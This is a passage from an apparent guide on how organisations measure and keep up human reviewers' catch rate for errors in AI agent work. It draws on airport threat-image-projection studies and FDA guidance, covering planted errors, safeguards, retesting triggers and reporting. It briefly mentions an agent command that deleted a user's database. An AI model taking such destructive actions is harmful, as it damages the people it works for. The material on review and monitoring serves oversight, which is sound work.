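Fatigue may also matter more in live work than in a short study. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over a session. Researchers running a trial could measure this change in people who review agent work by logging when each review takes place.

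### Planting errors in the live queue

After the trial, an organisation can keep measuring the catch rate by planting errors in everyday work. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, she inspects the bag's image again without it; otherwise, the bag gets a further search.

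*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the largest set of evidence here. It covers about 1.2 million fake items that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport, where the system inserted a fake item into 2.9% of images, and 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate for fake items was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item in a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items in covert tests and a larger share of the fake ones. Catch rates for fake items are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would stop.

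The evidence that planting improves detection is much weaker. Planting is meant partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, and the catch rate for fake items did rise over the four years. But Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images, and their study had no comparison group without planted items. They also had no usable false-alarm rate, because the system counted false alarms together with bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

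Scoring one person reliably requires many plants. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 plants per screener, depending on the period.

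Few reviewers of agent work will see 100 planted changes. An engineer who reviews 24 changes a day, 2% of them planted, would need about 208 working days to see that many. A team of 20 such engineers would see 100 in about two weeks. Live planting is therefore useful for monitoring a team, but a poor basis for rewarding or punishing individuals.

### Keeping planted errors harmless and believable

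A fake bomb exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets through an ordinary bag. A planted error in agent work can be working code, and a reviewer who misses it has just approved it. An organisation needs several safeguards:

1. Put the planted version in a separate copy that can't reach live systems, and hold back the agent's real change until the reviewer has decided.
2. Keep a register of plants outside the review team, and make the release system block everything on it. Test the block with harmless edits first.
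3. Tell the reviewer about the plant as soon as she has decided, then have her review the real change, which nobody has checked yet.
4. Keep plants out of urgent work. Commands that take effect on approval, like the one that deleted Grigorev's database, belong in a simulated system.
5. Keep planted errors, and reviewers' comments on them, away from people and agents who might build on them or learn from them.

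Reviewers should know, as the airport's screeners did, that some cases in their queue are planted. Otherwise, the first planted case they discover may make them distrust everything in the queue.

Buser and colleagues warn that when immediate feedback shows that no fake item is present, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An engineer could likewise dismiss her doubts about a suspicious change after learning that it wasn't planted. Her flag should stay open until someone resolves the concern she raised.

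Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the fake item lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. The researchers estimated that this made screeners about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss the item, which raised the overall catch rate by only about one point. Leaving out images of simple, uncluttered bags lowered the catch rate by about 10 points, so where the system put the fake items distorted the score much more than whether they looked fake. These estimates come from a statistical model of existing images, and other differences between the images may explain part of them. For agent work, they suggest that choosing which changes receive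 planted errors deserves at least as much care as disguising the edits.

Distinctive agent errors are probably easier to recognise on a second viewing than airport images, so a team should see each plant only once. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing easy items when the average catch rate approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes doesn't measure differences between people. But replacing easy plants with harder ones lowers the catch rate even if reviewers haven't changed. To track the catch rate over time, the organisation should create new plants by the same procedure every time, from errors found in recent audits. If the audits show that reviewers catch plants much more often than real errors, the plants have become too easy.

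### When to run a new study

Not every update invalidates a result. What matters is whether it changes the errors, what reviewers see, or the reviewers themselves:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent runs faster but produces the same work | No new study |
| The mix of tasks shifts within the range the study covered | Reweight the existing results |
| The interface or the format of summaries changes | New study, with the same cases and new reviewers |
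| A different group takes over the reviewing | New study, with the same cases and reviewers from that group |
| The agent gets a new model, instructions, tools or permissions | Silent trial, then a study with new cases if its errors or its accounts of its work differ |
| Developers retrain the checker | New study with new cases |

A new agent that makes fewer errors may still need a new study. If an update halves the error rate by removing the mistakes that reviewers used to catch, review becomes much less useful, and nearly as many errors may get through as before. A sudden fall in the catch rate for errors planted in live work is also a reason to investigate, even if nobody has announced an update.

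New cases are expensive, so teams will want to reuse old ones. The FDA discourages this after retraining, and a manufacturer that reuses cases anyway should show that the reuse doesn't unreasonably bias the result. If developers have changed only something like the appearance of the marks, using new readers who don't know the earlier results may be enough.

Besides limits on access and reuse, the FDA recommends drawing cases at random from a growing collection and telling developers only the summary results. The manufacturer should also log who used the data, under what conditions and with what results, even for tests it never submitted to the agency. Without that log, a company could try ten versions of a checker on the same cases and report only the best.

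The agency also wants separate results for reused and fresh cases. If a checker marks 36 of 40 reused errors but only 28 of 40 fresh ones, the 20-point gap suggests that its developers have tuned it to the old cases, perhaps by accident. For agents, the limits on access to test cases also have to cover outside services, because a company that sends its cases to a hosted model may be giving them to the developer of that model's next version.

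### What a report should state

The FDA asks manufacturers for many of the items below, and the others cover problems specific to agents. Others need this information to judge a study:

- **Purpose:** the decision the study should inform, the main outcome, and the result that would count as success, all fixed in advance.
- **Agent and checker:** versions, instructions, tools and permissions, and the dates of the recorded runs.
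- **Arms:** what reviewers saw in each, the order of the arms, the method of randomisation, and how the agent performed alone.
- **Reviewers:** their number, experience and recruitment, the training they received, and what they knew about the share of faulty cases.
- **Cases:** the tasks they represent, the number of faulty and sound cases, the source of the errors, and how the researchers selected the runs.
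- **Working conditions:** time limits, actual review times, the tools available, and whether decisions had real consequences.
- **Reference standard:** who established the errors and how, how often experts disagreed, and what happened to errors that nobody had planted.
- **Scoring:** what a reviewer had to identify to get credit for a catch, and who matched the reports to the errors.
- **Results:** hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes in each arm, with the catch rate for every error.
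- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for the difference between arms, whether it covers new reviewers and new cases, and the software used to calculate it.
- **Sample size:** the variance estimates behind it, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect.
- **Departures from the plan:** missing judgements, excluded cases and changes to the analysis.
- **Reuse:** which cases earlier tests had used, who had access to them, and separate results for fresh cases.
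- **Live use:** the expected error rate, the share of flags that would be right at that rate, and the changes that would require a new study.
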